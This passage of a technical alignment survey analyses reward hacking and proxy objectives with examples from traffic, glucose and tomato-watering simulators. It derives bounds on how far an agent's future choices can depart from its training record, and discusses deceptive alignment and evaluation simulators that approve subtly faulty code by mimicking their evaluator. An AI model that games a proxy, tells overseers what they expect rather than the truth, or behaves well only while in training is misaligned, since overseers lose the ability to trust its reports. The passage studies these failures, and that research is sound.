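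Coverage must also hold for the situations the agent reaches, and small changes in its choices can compound over many steps. An agent that makes one action twice as likely at each of ten steps can make the final situation $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as likely. Laidlaw and colleagues show this effect in a simulator of diabetes patients, where the proxy puts weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that is only slightly more likely than the original to give a little less insulin leads to typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They also prove that almost no distance measure that compares two policies' choices situation by situation can give a lower bound on the change in true reward.

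Their experiments show how badly a proxy can fail once an agent optimises it. They used five environments, including the traffic and diabetes simulators. In a third, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. In each environment they built an ordinary base policy and checked that the proxy correlated with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. They then trained one policy on the proxy alone and others with a penalty for departing from the base policy's distribution of situations and actions. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better).

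| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In all five cases, training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, and training with the penalty did better. The last column somewhat overstates the benefit, because it reports the best of several penalty strengths, and designers who couldn't see the true reward would have had to guess which to use. In the language-model case, a larger reward model stood in for human judgement. The penalty also can't be applied to an inner objective, because it is subtracted from the proxy during training and nobody can edit $Y^*$ in that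 way. Designers could still use external controls to restrict a deployed agent to familiar situations and actions.

One might hope to do without coverage by making the proxy good enough. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information about the true objective a proxy must then contain. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and maximises a proxy defined on outcomes. Let $V^\dagger$ be the lowest expected true reward that counts as safe. Let $v$ be roughly what an equally capable agent would achieve with an objective unrelated to the true one (its expected true reward plus half a standard deviation). Finally, let $p$ be the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. If the agent reaches the safety threshold, the information $I$ that the proxy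 carries about the true objective satisfies

$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{v} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-v}\right] \text{ bits}.$$

The bracket grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor $1/p$ arises because the proxy has to rank many outcomes correctly, in case the agent can't reach the best ones. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $v = 0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a million, the requirement is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with modern training datasets. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that it may take terabytes to specify a single safe outcome, and that the proxy may have to cover millions or billions of them. Their pessimism therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which the theorem takes as an input.

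The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about the others. A second version allows perfect generalisation within clusters of similar outcomes and none between them. Trained networks presumably fall between these extremes, a case Marklund and colleagues leave to later work. They also prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy combined with some limited strength of optimisation does better than the best policy chosen without any information, however little information the designers can convey. The limit penalises departures from such uninformed policies, so it acts as a form of coverage. The proof shows that a suitable strength exists but does not give designers a way to find it.

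### Correlated in training

Designers might know only that $Y$ and $Y^*$ have some correlation $r$ over the training cases. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy by such a correlation, measured on the base policy's behaviour. They do so because designers tend to pick rewards that track their goal in the behaviour they have in mind. The correlation still limits the damage if there is coverage.

To see how, rescale both objectives to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training cases, and call them $y$ and $y^*$. Let $w = \nu/\mu$ be the factor by which each combination of situation and action becomes more or less common. The deployment average of any quantity is its training average after weighting by $w$. Now split $y$ into a part that follows $y^*$ and a remainder $e$:

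$$y = r\,y^* + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;e.$$

Over the training cases, $e$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with $y^*$. If $m$ is the deployment average of $y^*$, the first part contributes $rm$. The training data put no other limit on $e$, so in the worst case it is lowest exactly where $w$ is highest. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[y] \;\ge\; r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}, \qquad \text{where } \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2] - 1.$$

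The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how far deployment departs from training. It is 0 if the two are the same and at most $\kappa - 1$ under coverage. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a looser bound of this kind, and Liu and colleagues found the exact worst case with a longer argument that uses Lagrange multipliers.

Designers can measure $m$ in reward hacking because they know the proxy. They can't measure it when the proxy is an inner objective, but they may still know the sign of $m$. If the environment stays the same and only the policy changes, the agent could have kept its old policy, so the new one must score at least as well on the agent's own objective, and $m \ge 0$. The right-hand side of the bound increases with $m$, so the worst case is $m = 0$. Expected $Y$ then falls by at most $\sigma_Y\sqrt{(1-r^2)(\kappa-1)}$, where $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of $Y$ in training. Neither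 paper states this corollary, which requires no knowledge of $Y^*$ beyond $r$. Since $Y$ lies between 0 and 1, $\sigma_Y$ is at most 0.5. With $r = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 2$, the fall is therefore at most 0.22. With $\kappa = 10$ the limit rises to 0.65, and reducing it to about 0.21 would require $r = 0.99$.

If the environment changes too, $m$ can be negative. The worst case is then a fall of $\chi$ standard deviations, whatever the value of $r$. The same limit holds for any agent, since the new environment may be harder to do well in.

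El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka studied what happens when an agent can optimise a proxy without limit, for several families of probability distributions, and Maier and colleagues summarise the results. The outcome depends on whether extreme values of the discrepancy $Y^* - Y$ are more common than extreme values of $Y$. If they are less common, the options with the highest $Y^*$ are mostly good and optimisation remains useful. If they are more common, the highest scores increasingly come from options with a large discrepancy. The correlation between $Y^*$ and $Y$ among the top options then falls to zero or becomes negative, and further optimisation can lower expected $Y$. Maier and colleagues consider this harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose systems, because the discrepancy can grow along any dimension that the proxy leaves unconstrained, though they acknowledge that this is a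 judgement about an unmeasured quantity. Limiting utility to the range from 0 to 1 excludes the worst case in these results, where expected $Y$ falls without bound.

### One agreement rate is not enough

Bellot and colleagues use conditional probabilities in place of a correlation coefficient, and they bound the agent's choices rather than its losses. In their example, the medical AI system has developed its own concept of how a patient's disease is progressing, $Y^*$, and pursues it in place of the biomarker $Y$ that the designers chose. Both take the values 0 and 1. The observer assumes that when the biomarker indicates health, the system's own concept usually does too:

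$$P_d(Y^* = 1 \mid Y = 1, Z = z) \ge \alpha \quad\text{for every decision } d \text{ and every value } z.$$

When the system pursues $Y$ itself and has no information about individual patients, the bound of Theorem 1 is

$$\Delta_{d>d'} \ge P_d(z, Y=1) + P_{d'}(z, Y=0) - 1.$$

In the medical example this gives the $-0.4$ and $-0.8$ found earlier. If the system pursues $Y^*$, the formula needs $P_d(z, Y^*=1)$ and $P_{d'}(z, Y^*=0)$, which the observer can't see. The assumption gives a lower limit of $\alpha P_d(z, Y=1)$ for the former probability. It gives no lower limit above zero for the latter, since the system might regard every patient who received $d'$ as healthy, including those whom the biomarker shows to be ill. The result is

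$$\Delta_{d>d'} \ge \alpha\,P_d(z, Y=1) - 1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, this gives $0.9 \times 0.4 - 1 = -0.64$ for decision 1 over decision 0 and $0.9 \times 0.2 - 1 = -0.82$ for decision 0 over decision 1. Bellot and colleagues describe these values as slightly lower than those for exact alignment and conclude that the bounds for approximately inner-aligned agents are wider but possibly informative.

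The bounds are informative in the sense that they exceed $-1$, the lowest possible gap, but this one-sided assumption can never rule out a decision. Both $\alpha$ and the probability it multiplies are at most 1, so the right-hand side is never positive, however much data the observer has and however well the agent did in training. Even $\alpha = 1$ doesn't help. A system for which $Y^* = 1$ whatever happens to the patient agrees with the designers about every healthy patient, so it satisfies the assumption perfectly. But it has no reason to prefer one treatment to another, so nothing limits what it might choose.

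### Adding the second rate

To rule out a decision, the observer must also know how often the agent approves of outcomes that the designers consider bad. The extension below does not appear in Bellot and colleagues' paper, but it uses their method. Suppose that

$$P_d(Y^* = 1 \mid Y = 0, Z = z) \le \beta \quad\text{for every decision } d \text{ and every value } z.$$

Of the training cases with decision $d'$ and $Z = z$ in which $Y = 0$, at least a share $1-\beta$ then also have $Y^* = 0$. So $P_{d'}(z, Y^*=0)$ is at least $(1-\beta)P_{d'}(z, Y=0)$, and the bound becomes

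$$\Delta_{d>d'} \ge \alpha\,P_d(z, Y=1) + (1-\beta)\,P_{d'}(z, Y=0) - 1.$$

The new bound reduces to the one-sided bound when $\beta = 1$, which places no limit on how often the agent approves of bad outcomes, and to the bound for exact alignment when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. It is tight given $\alpha$ and $\beta$, because the agent's approval rates could be least favourable for both decisions at once. Under $d$, the agent might approve of good outcomes only as often as $\alpha$ requires and never approve of bad ones. Under $d'$, it might approve of every good outcome and approve of bad ones as often as $\beta$ permits.

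This bound can be positive. Suppose that in training $P_d(z, Y=1) = 0.90$ and $P_{d'}(z, Y=0) = 0.80$. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gap is at least $0.81 + 0.72 - 1 = 0.53$, so the observer can rule out $d'$ without knowing the agent's objective. Exact alignment would have given 0.70. The decisions differ so clearly in training that lower rates of agreement would also suffice. If $\alpha$ and $1-\beta$ are equal, the bound stays positive until they fall to about 0.59.

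In general, replacing $Y$ with a proxy costs the observer

$$(1-\alpha)\,P_d(z, Y=1) + \beta\,P_{d'}(z, Y=0),$$

which is at most $(1-\alpha)+\beta$. The two error rates thus use up the margin in the same way as $2\varepsilon$ did, even though the objectives may now disagree completely about an individual patient. Since the cost is never negative, the observer can rule out a decision for a proxy-pursuing agent only if the same data would rule it out for an exactly aligned one.

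If the agent sees a context $c$ before deciding, and the rates hold within each context, the observer can adapt Theorem 1 by replacing the average utility $\mu_d$ with $\alpha\mu_d$ in the lower limit $L_d$, and $\mu_{d'}$ with $\mu_{d'} + \beta(1-\mu_{d'})$ in the upper limit $H_{d'}$.

Both assumptions have to hold for every decision, because an agreement rate averaged over the whole training record can be 99.9% even if the agent and the designers disagree every time about an action taken once in 1,000 cases. An observer who used the average would repeat the customer-service mistake. A single correlation coefficient can't replace the two assumptions either, because it also depends on how common good outcomes are. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$ met exactly, the correlation between $Y$ and $Y^*$ is 0.8 if half of all cases turn out well, and about 0.26 if 99% do.

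### Why the link need not hold in unfamiliar cases

Bellot and colleagues point out that their framework doesn't require the observer to know how $Y$ and $Y^*$ are related after the change, even though the two could then diverge. This follows from how the proof of Theorem 1 divides the population.

The intervention doesn't affect patients who would have had $Z = z$ anyway, so the training rates still apply to them. For all other patients, a share $1 - P(z)$, the bound already assumes the worst possible values of the agent's own utilities, so the gap can't be smaller than the bound allows, whatever values $Y^*$ takes for them. In the example with a gap of 0.53, suppose that $P(z) = 0.9$ for both decisions. The observer could then still rule out $d'$ even if the agent's objective were the exact opposite of the designers' for the remaining tenth of the population.

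This protection holds only if the intervention covers everything that changes. Suppose $Y^*$ depends on whether the agent is still in training, as it might if the agent values something that only deployment makes possible. Deployment then fixes a second variable at a value it never had in training. The share of familiar cases falls to zero, and so does every term in the bound except the $-1$. An observer who left this variable out would apply the training rates to patients for whom they no longer hold, and could be confidently wrong.

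### Imperfect beliefs and imperfect choices

The bounds for a proxy still assume that the agent predicts the effects of its decisions correctly in training and always takes the option it likes best. The observer can make the same allowances here as in Theorem 1, for prediction errors (measured by total variation) and for a threshold $\lambda$ below which the agent overlooks differences. An error of up to $\delta$ can lower each of the two probabilities by at most $\delta$, so the observer can rule out $d'$ if

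$$\alpha\,P_d(z, Y=1) + (1-\beta)\,P_{d'}(z, Y=0) > 1 + 2\delta + \lambda.$$

The table applies this to three sets of training data, with $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0$. Each entry is the lowest possible gap in favour of the better-performing decision, and a positive entry means the observer can rule out the alternative.

| Training data | Exact alignment | $\alpha$ only | $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ |
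|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical example, 40% with $Z=1$ | −0.40 | −0.64 | −0.46 | −0.66 |
| Medical example, 80% with $Z=1$ | 0.20 | −0.28 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Joint probabilities of 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.19 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

In the middle row, the observer can tolerate an imperfect objective or slightly imperfect beliefs, but the margin is too small to allow much of both. After the two agreement rates are accounted for, a prediction error of 0.04 uses up the rest of the margin. In the bottom row, the observer could rule out the alternative even for an agent that overlooks differences of up to 0.3.

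It is also harder to justify assuming that the error $\delta$ is small for a proxy. Bellot and colleagues defend grounding by arguing that reinforcement learning teaches an agent the consequences of its decisions. In the medical example, training rewards the system according to the biomarker $Y$, and nothing in the reward corrects its predictions about its own concept of disease, $Y^*$. If $Y^*$ depends only on things that the system observes, the system may learn to predict $Y^*$ anyway. Otherwise $\delta$ could be large for $Y^*$ even when the system predicts $Y$ almost perfectly, and the observer has no record of $Y^*$ to check against.

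## The case that past behaviour cannot limit future behaviour

The bounds so far depend on things an observer may not know: exactly how the environment will change, how often the situation in question occurred in training, and how closely the agent's objective follows the designers'. A sceptic can argue that without this knowledge, past behaviour does not limit future behaviour. Bellot and colleagues proved the first part of that argument themselves.

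### When nobody knows how the environment will change

Theorem 1 requires a change that the observer can describe exactly, such as a drug that fixes every patient's blood pressure at $Z = 1$. Designers often know only which part of the environment will change. For example, patients at another hospital may have different blood pressures for reasons nobody has worked out. Theorem 3 covers this case. Suppose an agent is grounded in the training environment and learns only that the mechanism behind $Z$ will be different. The observer then cannot rule out any decision in any context, and the preference gap between any two decisions could be as low as $-1$. This is true whatever the training data contain, and even if the agent pursues $Y$ itself.

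Bellot and colleagues prove the theorem for binary variables by giving each case a hidden response type, but there is a shorter argument. In training, each patient had one of the two blood pressure values, and the data don't show how that patient would have responded with the other. The agent might believe that with the other value, decision 1 would cure nobody and decision 0 would cure everybody. It might also believe that the new mechanism gives every patient the opposite of the value they would have had in training. Both beliefs fit the training data perfectly, and together they make the agent expect 0 from decision 1 and 1 from decision 0. The bound in Theorem 1 comes entirely from patients whose blood pressure the intervention doesn't alter, and after an unspecified shift there may be no such patients.

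The worst case comes from how the agent interprets a vague warning. Even if the new hospital were almost identical to the old one, the observer could not predict the agent's choice without knowing what the agent thinks has changed.

The obvious remedy is to tell the agent more. Theorem 4 assumes that the shifted variables are among those the agent sees before deciding, and that both the observer and the agent know how common each context will be in the new environment. Such data may well exist before deployment, since demographic records cover most regions of the world, while evidence about treatments is patchier. Let $q$ be the share of cases in context $c$ after the change, let $s$ be their share in training, and let $\mu_d$ be the average utility of decision $d$ in that context in training. If the decision doesn't affect these shares, the theorem gives

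$$\Delta_{d>d'} \ge 1 - \frac{2\,(1-P(z)) + s\,(1-\mu_d+\mu_{d'})}{q}.$$

This is the version from the paper's appendix; the one in the main text has a sign reversed.

In Example 3, the hospital trained its system mostly on young patients and is considering using it for older ones. In training, 40% of patients had $Z = 1$, and 90% of the older patients will. The lower bounds for patients with $Z = 1$ are $-0.55$ for decision 1 over decision 0 and $-1$ for decision 0 over decision 1, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

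The first bound can be worked out for a group of 100 older patients, of whom 90 have $Z = 1$. At most 60 of these 90 are of types that had $Z = 0$ in training, so at least 30 are of familiar types. In the worst case, decision 1 cures only those 30, while decision 0 cures all 60 unfamiliar patients and 20 familiar ones, so the gap is $(30-80)/90$, or about $-0.55$. The second bound is looser than necessary, which Bellot and colleagues acknowledge can happen with this theorem, because the formula in effect allows decision 1 to cure 100 of the 90 patients. Capping that number at 90 raises the bound from $-1$ to about $-0.89$.

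With better training data, Theorem 4 can rule decisions out. If 80% of the training patients had $Z = 1$, with the same cure rates among them, the gap in favour of decision 1 would be at least $1 - 0.8/0.9 \approx 0.11$.

But the theorem assumes that only the mechanism behind $Z$ has changed. Older patients may respond differently to a treatment even at the same blood pressure. An observer with data on blood pressure alone could not detect this, and would then be using a bound whose main assumption is false.

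### When the context is rare

Theorem 1 can also fail to rule anything out when the observer knows exactly what will change. In its simple form, the theorem rules out $d'$ only if the observed advantage of $d$ over $d'$, multiplied by $P(c,z)$, exceeds $1 - P(z)$. Suppose that $P(z) = 0.9$, so the change affects only a tenth of cases, and $P(c,z) = 0.05$. The observed advantage is at most 1, so the product is at most 0.05, which is less than 0.1. The observer could not rule out $d'$ even if $d$ had always succeeded in this context and $d'$ had always failed.

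In the worst case, the intervention moves all the unfamiliar cases, a tenth of the population, into context $c$, where they outnumber the familiar cases two to one.

A decision can be ruled out only in contexts where $P(c,z)$ exceeds $1 - P(z)$. Because the values of $P(c,z)$ across all contexts add up to at most $P(z)$, there are at most eight such contexts when $P(z) = 0.9$ and at most 98 when $P(z) = 0.99$. An agent that takes images or text as input faces vastly more contexts. Even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels can take $2^{100}$ forms, or about $10^{30}$. If only one training case in a million were unfamiliar, fewer than a million of those images could meet this condition. For nearly all the others, the bound would be close to $-1$.

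In practice, a system trained on photographs may see each one only once, so the observer cannot compare two decisions in the same context. Grouping similar photographs only partly solves this, because the agent responds to the individual photograph. A positive gap for a group shows that the agent prefers $d$ to $d'$ for at least one photograph in it, but the agent may still choose $d'$ for others.

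Knowing some of the causal structure in advance can help a great deal. Suppose the context is the patient's age, and the agent believes, correctly, that the second drug doesn't change anyone's age. The drug then can't bring new patients into context $c$. The only unfamiliar patients there are those of the same age who did not have $Z = z$ in training, and the same method of proof gives the test

$$P(z \mid c)\,(\mu_d-\mu_{d'}) > 1 - P(z \mid c).$$

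The rarity of the context no longer matters. If 90% of patients of that age had $Z = z$, the observer can rule out $d'$ whenever its observed disadvantage exceeds one ninth. Bellot and colleagues don't state this version, but it needs only a small change to their argument.

Their own example of structural knowledge, Example 6, uses the milder assumption about hidden common causes and does not involve rare contexts. The assumption has to hold only within each group of patients who share a value of $W$. Each group's response to treatment at $Z = z$ then carries over from training, and the observer is uncertain only about the size of the groups after the change. The size of the group with $W = w$ lies between $P(w,z)$ and $P(w,z) + 1 - P(z)$.

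The paper gives a formula without numbers, but the medical example can illustrate it. Suppose $W$ records whether a patient is physically fit, and half the training patients with $Z = 1$ were fit. Among patients with $Z = 1$, decision 1 cured everyone, while decision 0 cured only the fit patients. After the change, between 20% and 80% of all patients will be fit. Decision 1 should still cure everyone and decision 0 at most 80%, so the gap is at least 0.2, compared with a lower bound of $-0.4$ without the assumption. The observer can now rule out decision 0, because the assumption excludes world models such as A and B, in which some patients with $Z = 1$ would not recover under decision 1.

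Such assumptions are harder to find for images. The age argument works because the drug doesn't change the context, but a change in the environment will often be visible in an image, as blue doors would be in the mazes. The observer could condition only on the parts of the image that the change doesn't affect. But then $P(z \mid c)$ refers to how often those exact parts appeared with a blue door, and they may have appeared only once in training, with a red door.

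Computing the bounds is a further obstacle, because each combination of causal structure and question has traditionally needed its own derivation. Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, train a neural network on synthetic causal models to estimate the bounds. The network takes a dataset and returns a distribution over the possible answers to a causal question. In theory, the range of that distribution approaches the exact bounds as the dataset grows. In tests on systems of two binary variables, the average width of the network's intervals fell from 0.70 with 10 samples to 0.63 with 400. An older sampling method also reached 0.63 with 400 samples, but took about 1.5 seconds compared with the network's 25 milliseconds. Most of the remaining width is due to different causal models fitting the same data, so more samples would not remove it.

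Bellot and Dhir suggest giving the network a known causal diagram as an extra input, as the reply about causal structure calls for, but they did not test this. Their method also relies on a standard form of causal model that needs $k \cdot 2^k$ hidden states when a variable with $k$ values influences a binary outcome and shares a hidden cause with it. That is 8 states for a binary variable and about $10^{32}$ for one with 100 values, so the method can't be applied directly to images or text.

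### When many objectives fit the same behaviour

Both arguments apply even to an agent that pursues $Y$. If the inner objective is unknown, the sceptic can also argue that very different objectives can produce the same behaviour. In Levine's example, a delivery drone sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a motorway as the destination. Someone who saw only the landing could attribute it to a false belief, a harmful goal or poor planning.

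Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) made this point precise in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is whatever procedure turns the reward into a policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. Suppose an observer knows the whole policy $\pi$, including what the agent would do in situations it has never met. At least three explanations always fit:

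- The agent is perfectly rational, and its reward is 1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else.
- The agent is perfectly irrational. It has the opposite reward and always chooses the option that is worst by its own standards.
- The agent has no preferences, and its planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

The first two attribute exactly opposite preferences to the agent. Any reward is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner.

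Picking the simplest explanation is not a reliable way to find the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the planner and the reward. Any pair that produces $\pi$ contains enough information to compute $\pi$, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three explanations consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. The true explanation may well be more complex, because it has to separate what the agent wants from the mistakes it makes, and the policy doesn't contain that distinction. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must make assumptions about rationality that cannot come from observing behaviour.

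This argument is hard to answer when applied to preferences, but it is weaker when applied to future actions. The three explanations all reproduce the same complete policy, so they predict the same action in every situation. An observer who only wants to predict the agent's actions does not need to choose among them.

The difficulty returns when the observer has seen only the training part of the policy. A hospital system might have settled into always choosing decision 1, and would go on doing so whatever it learned about the second drug. In training, it would look the same as a system that maximises expected utility with world model B, which would switch to decision 0. Bellot and colleagues exclude the system that acts from habit by assuming that the agent at least approximately maximises expected utility. This is an assumption about the planner, the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann show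 to be necessary. The designers of an AI system have evidence for it that doesn't come from past behaviour, since they know the learning algorithm and can examine the parameters.

Assuming a perfectly rational agent does not settle the matter either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) catalogues the ways a reward function can change without affecting the behaviour an observer sees. The table lists several such changes that leave the optimal behaviour in training unchanged. Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ the next state, $\Phi$ any function that assigns a number to each state, and $\gamma$ the discount factor.

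| Change to the reward | Is optimal behaviour still the same if the environment's workings change? |
|---|---|
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | Yes |
| Add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step | Yes |
| Redistribute reward among the possible next states, keeping the same average | Not necessarily |
| Alter rewards in any way that leaves the same actions optimal in training | Not necessarily |
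| Alter rewards for steps that cannot occur in training | Not necessarily |

The first two do not affect prediction. In the second, the agent receives a bonus on entering a state and gives it back on leaving, so the bonuses cancel along any path. The third can make predictions fail. Suppose pressing a button lights a red lamp or a green lamp with equal probability, and the agent could instead take a safe option worth 0.4. The designers value either light at 1. One agent values only red light at 1, and another values only green light at 1. Both expect 0.5 from the button, so both press it, as the designers want. If a repair makes the button light only the green lamp, the agent that values red light switches to the safe option.

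However, a bound only has to hold for every objective that remains possible, so the observer doesn't need to identify the agent's objective. The agreement rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ work this way. In the lamp example, each agent approves of only half the outcomes that the designers approve of, so an observer who could establish that $\alpha \ge 0.9$ would rule out both agents without knowing what the observed agent wanted.

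The sceptic can answer that no record of button presses could establish $\alpha \ge 0.9$, because all three objectives lead to the same presses. Bellot and colleagues agree that nothing follows about the agent's choices without an assumption about how $Y$ and $Y^*$ are related, and their bound falls to $-1$ at $\alpha = 0$. Evidence for the rates must come from somewhere other than the agent's choices, and a deceptively aligned agent would make that evidence harder to collect.

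### When all the feedback was correct

Designers might do better by training the agent to report what it believes, and then asking it. But in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove that correct feedback alone cannot guarantee that the agent will report its beliefs. They consider a system that answers questions about things its developers cannot observe, such as whether code contains a subtle fault.

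In the theorem, an agent is a rule that returns a policy for each distribution of situations. It is robustly capable on a set of distributions if the policy it returns for each one is optimal. An answer is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. During training, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. An evaluation simulator is an agent that always answers as the evaluator would. A training strategy consists of a reward, a way of sampling data and a learning algorithm. The strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either.

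Rewarding true answers may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent, even though it seems a reasonable way to get honest answers. In most environments of the kind studied, an agent with enough capability and information is honest exactly when it is truthful. The risk can arise when the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but does on some other distribution, and the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions.

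To prove this, let $Y$ reward true answers and let $Y^*$ reward answers that match the evaluator's. The evaluator is always right in training, so the two objectives have the same optimal policies there. An agent that maximises $Y^*$ on every distribution therefore also maximises $Y$ in training, so it is robustly capable, and the strategy may produce it. On the distribution where the evaluator makes mistakes, this agent repeats them, while an honest agent with enough information gives the true answer. The same argument applies to any goal-environment ambiguity, such as the one between doors and red objects in the mazes, if the two objectives disagree badly somewhere else.

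In one example, a human engineer labels code as correct or faulty, and every label in the training data is right. One agent learns to predict whether the code is correct, and another learns to predict what the engineer would say. Both get full marks in training. When someone submits code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice, the first agent reports the faults and the second approves the code.

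Adding harder questions to the training data helps only if the feedback on them is also right. Friedl and colleagues show that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the agent can learn to predict them, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. It gets a higher reward by repeating the mistakes than by telling the truth.

Economists know how to get honest answers from people with fixed preferences. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the winner receives the object. A deployed AI system usually receives nothing for an honest answer, so its honesty depends on the objective it learned in training.

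The theorem is compatible with the bounds for agents that pursue a proxy, though the two may seem to conflict. Those bounds require the proxy to correlate with the real utility only in training, although Friedl and colleagues remark in a footnote that Bellot and colleagues consider only proxies that stay correlated after the environment changes. For an evaluation simulator, the correlation in training is perfect, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. The bound is still uninformative, because code with such subtle faults never appeared in training. If $Z = z$ means that the code has such faults, then $P(z) = 0$ and the bound is $-1$. The simulator is unpredictable only to the extent that deployment differs from training.

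The proof also does not establish how much harm an evaluation simulator would do. The simulator gives a wrong answer only where the evaluator would. If the evaluator would be wrong about 1% of the questions asked in deployment, the simulator does 1 percentage point worse than an agent that always tells the truth. The simulator does very badly only if deployment consists largely of questions that the evaluator gets wrong, which could happen if someone were choosing the code to deceive the engineer.

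Friedl, Ward and colleagues offer no solution, but each condition of the theorem suggests one. Developers could use a training strategy that favours honest agents over simulators with equally good records. They could base feedback on the agent's internal workings as well as its answers, for instance by using interpretability methods to find out what it believes. Or they could ensure that the evaluator is reliable on every question the agent will face, perhaps by restricting the questions. All three are demanding, and the framework makes the task easier than it is in practice by assuming that the agent and its developers think about the world in terms of the same variables.

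### What these results imply about likelihood

Each of these theorems shows that some world model, objective or agent fits a good record and leads to a bad result, but none shows that an agent with a good record will probably behave badly. The theorem about evaluation simulators shows that training may produce one, but it already assumes that training may produce any robustly capable agent. That assumption is consistent with training producing a simulator once in a billion runs or nearly every time.

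In the medical example, the observer knows how the two familiar patient types respond when $Z = 1$. Each of the two decisions may or may not cure each of the three unfamiliar types, which gives $2^6 = 64$ possible world models. The agent prefers decision 1 in 42 of these, is indifferent in 15, and prefers decision 0 in only 7. The bound of $-0.4$ comes from just one of the 64 models. If all 64 were equally likely, the agent would have about an 11% chance of preferring decision 0, the treatment that did worse in training. The observer would then have good reason to bet against that preference, but couldn't rule it out.

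The 11% depends on treating the 64 models as equally likely, though, and nothing in the training data supports that. If the three unfamiliar types all respond in the same way, perhaps because they share a medical condition, only four models remain. The agent prefers decision 0 in one of them, so if those four are equally likely, the chance rises to 25% with no change in the data.

Bellot and colleagues list the lack of probabilities as a possible limitation of their work, since their bounds cover every behaviour the data allow, however unlikely. For real systems, a probability would have to take account of the training process, which presumably favours policies that are easier for a given network to learn. An evaluation simulator has to predict an engineer's reactions to code, which could take more or less computation than checking the code. If it takes much less, training might produce simulators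 most of the time, even if every label is correct.

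## Training so that a nearly optimal agent cannot hold the wrong goal

Designers could change what training optimises so that every agent that does nearly as well as possible in training also serves the intended objective after deployment. They would then not need to know the agent's inner objective or its world model.

### Inner misalignment as a failure of optimisation

John Wentworth argued in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020) that if the training objective is right, inner misalignment can arise only because training stopped short of the optimum. An objective is right, in his sense, if every system that does well in training also does well in deployment. Suppose an agent trained on such an objective behaves badly in deployment. If it had the highest possible training score, then a top score did not guarantee good behaviour, so the objective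 wasn't right. If it had a lower score, the training algorithm failed to find a better agent. The argument also applies to deceptive alignment, because an agent that scores perfectly in training and does harm afterwards shows that the objective wasn't right.

Wentworth illustrated this with evolution, which selected humans for reproducing in their ancestral environment. A desire for birth control didn't reduce our ancestors' reproduction, because they had no birth control pills. He attributed this to a failure of the objective, since fitness in the old environment was a poor guide to fitness in the new one. Masturbation was always available and presumably wasted some effort, so a more thorough optimiser would have removed it. His model of a true inner alignment problem was "greedy genes", gene variants that bias inheritance in their own favour and so can spread even if they make the organism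 slightly less fit.

Several commenters objected that this definition makes nearly every failure after deployment a failure of the objective, because no training environment is identical to the real world. Wentworth then restated his argument with the change of environment as a separate condition, so that a right objective, no generalisation error and full optimisation together imply an aligned system. This version is hard to dispute, but it assumes there is no generalisation error, which is what a bound on behaviour outside the training distribution is supposed to prove.

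One commenter proposed removing the problem by imagining infinite data, so that every possible situation appears in training. Wentworth replied that how often each situation appears also matters, because a system that maximises an average will do worse in rare situations if that lets it do better in common ones. If the rare situations become common after deployment, the system does badly even though they all appeared in training.

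Alex Turner objects to the broader plan of capturing what we want in a loss function, training on it, and getting the AI system to care about nothing else. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary of his essay, *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), he argues that each step contains either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. The training method proposed by Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoids the last step because it sets conditions on what the agent does rather than on what it cares about, but it still needs a reward that is correct in every training situation.

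### Levels that distinguish two goals

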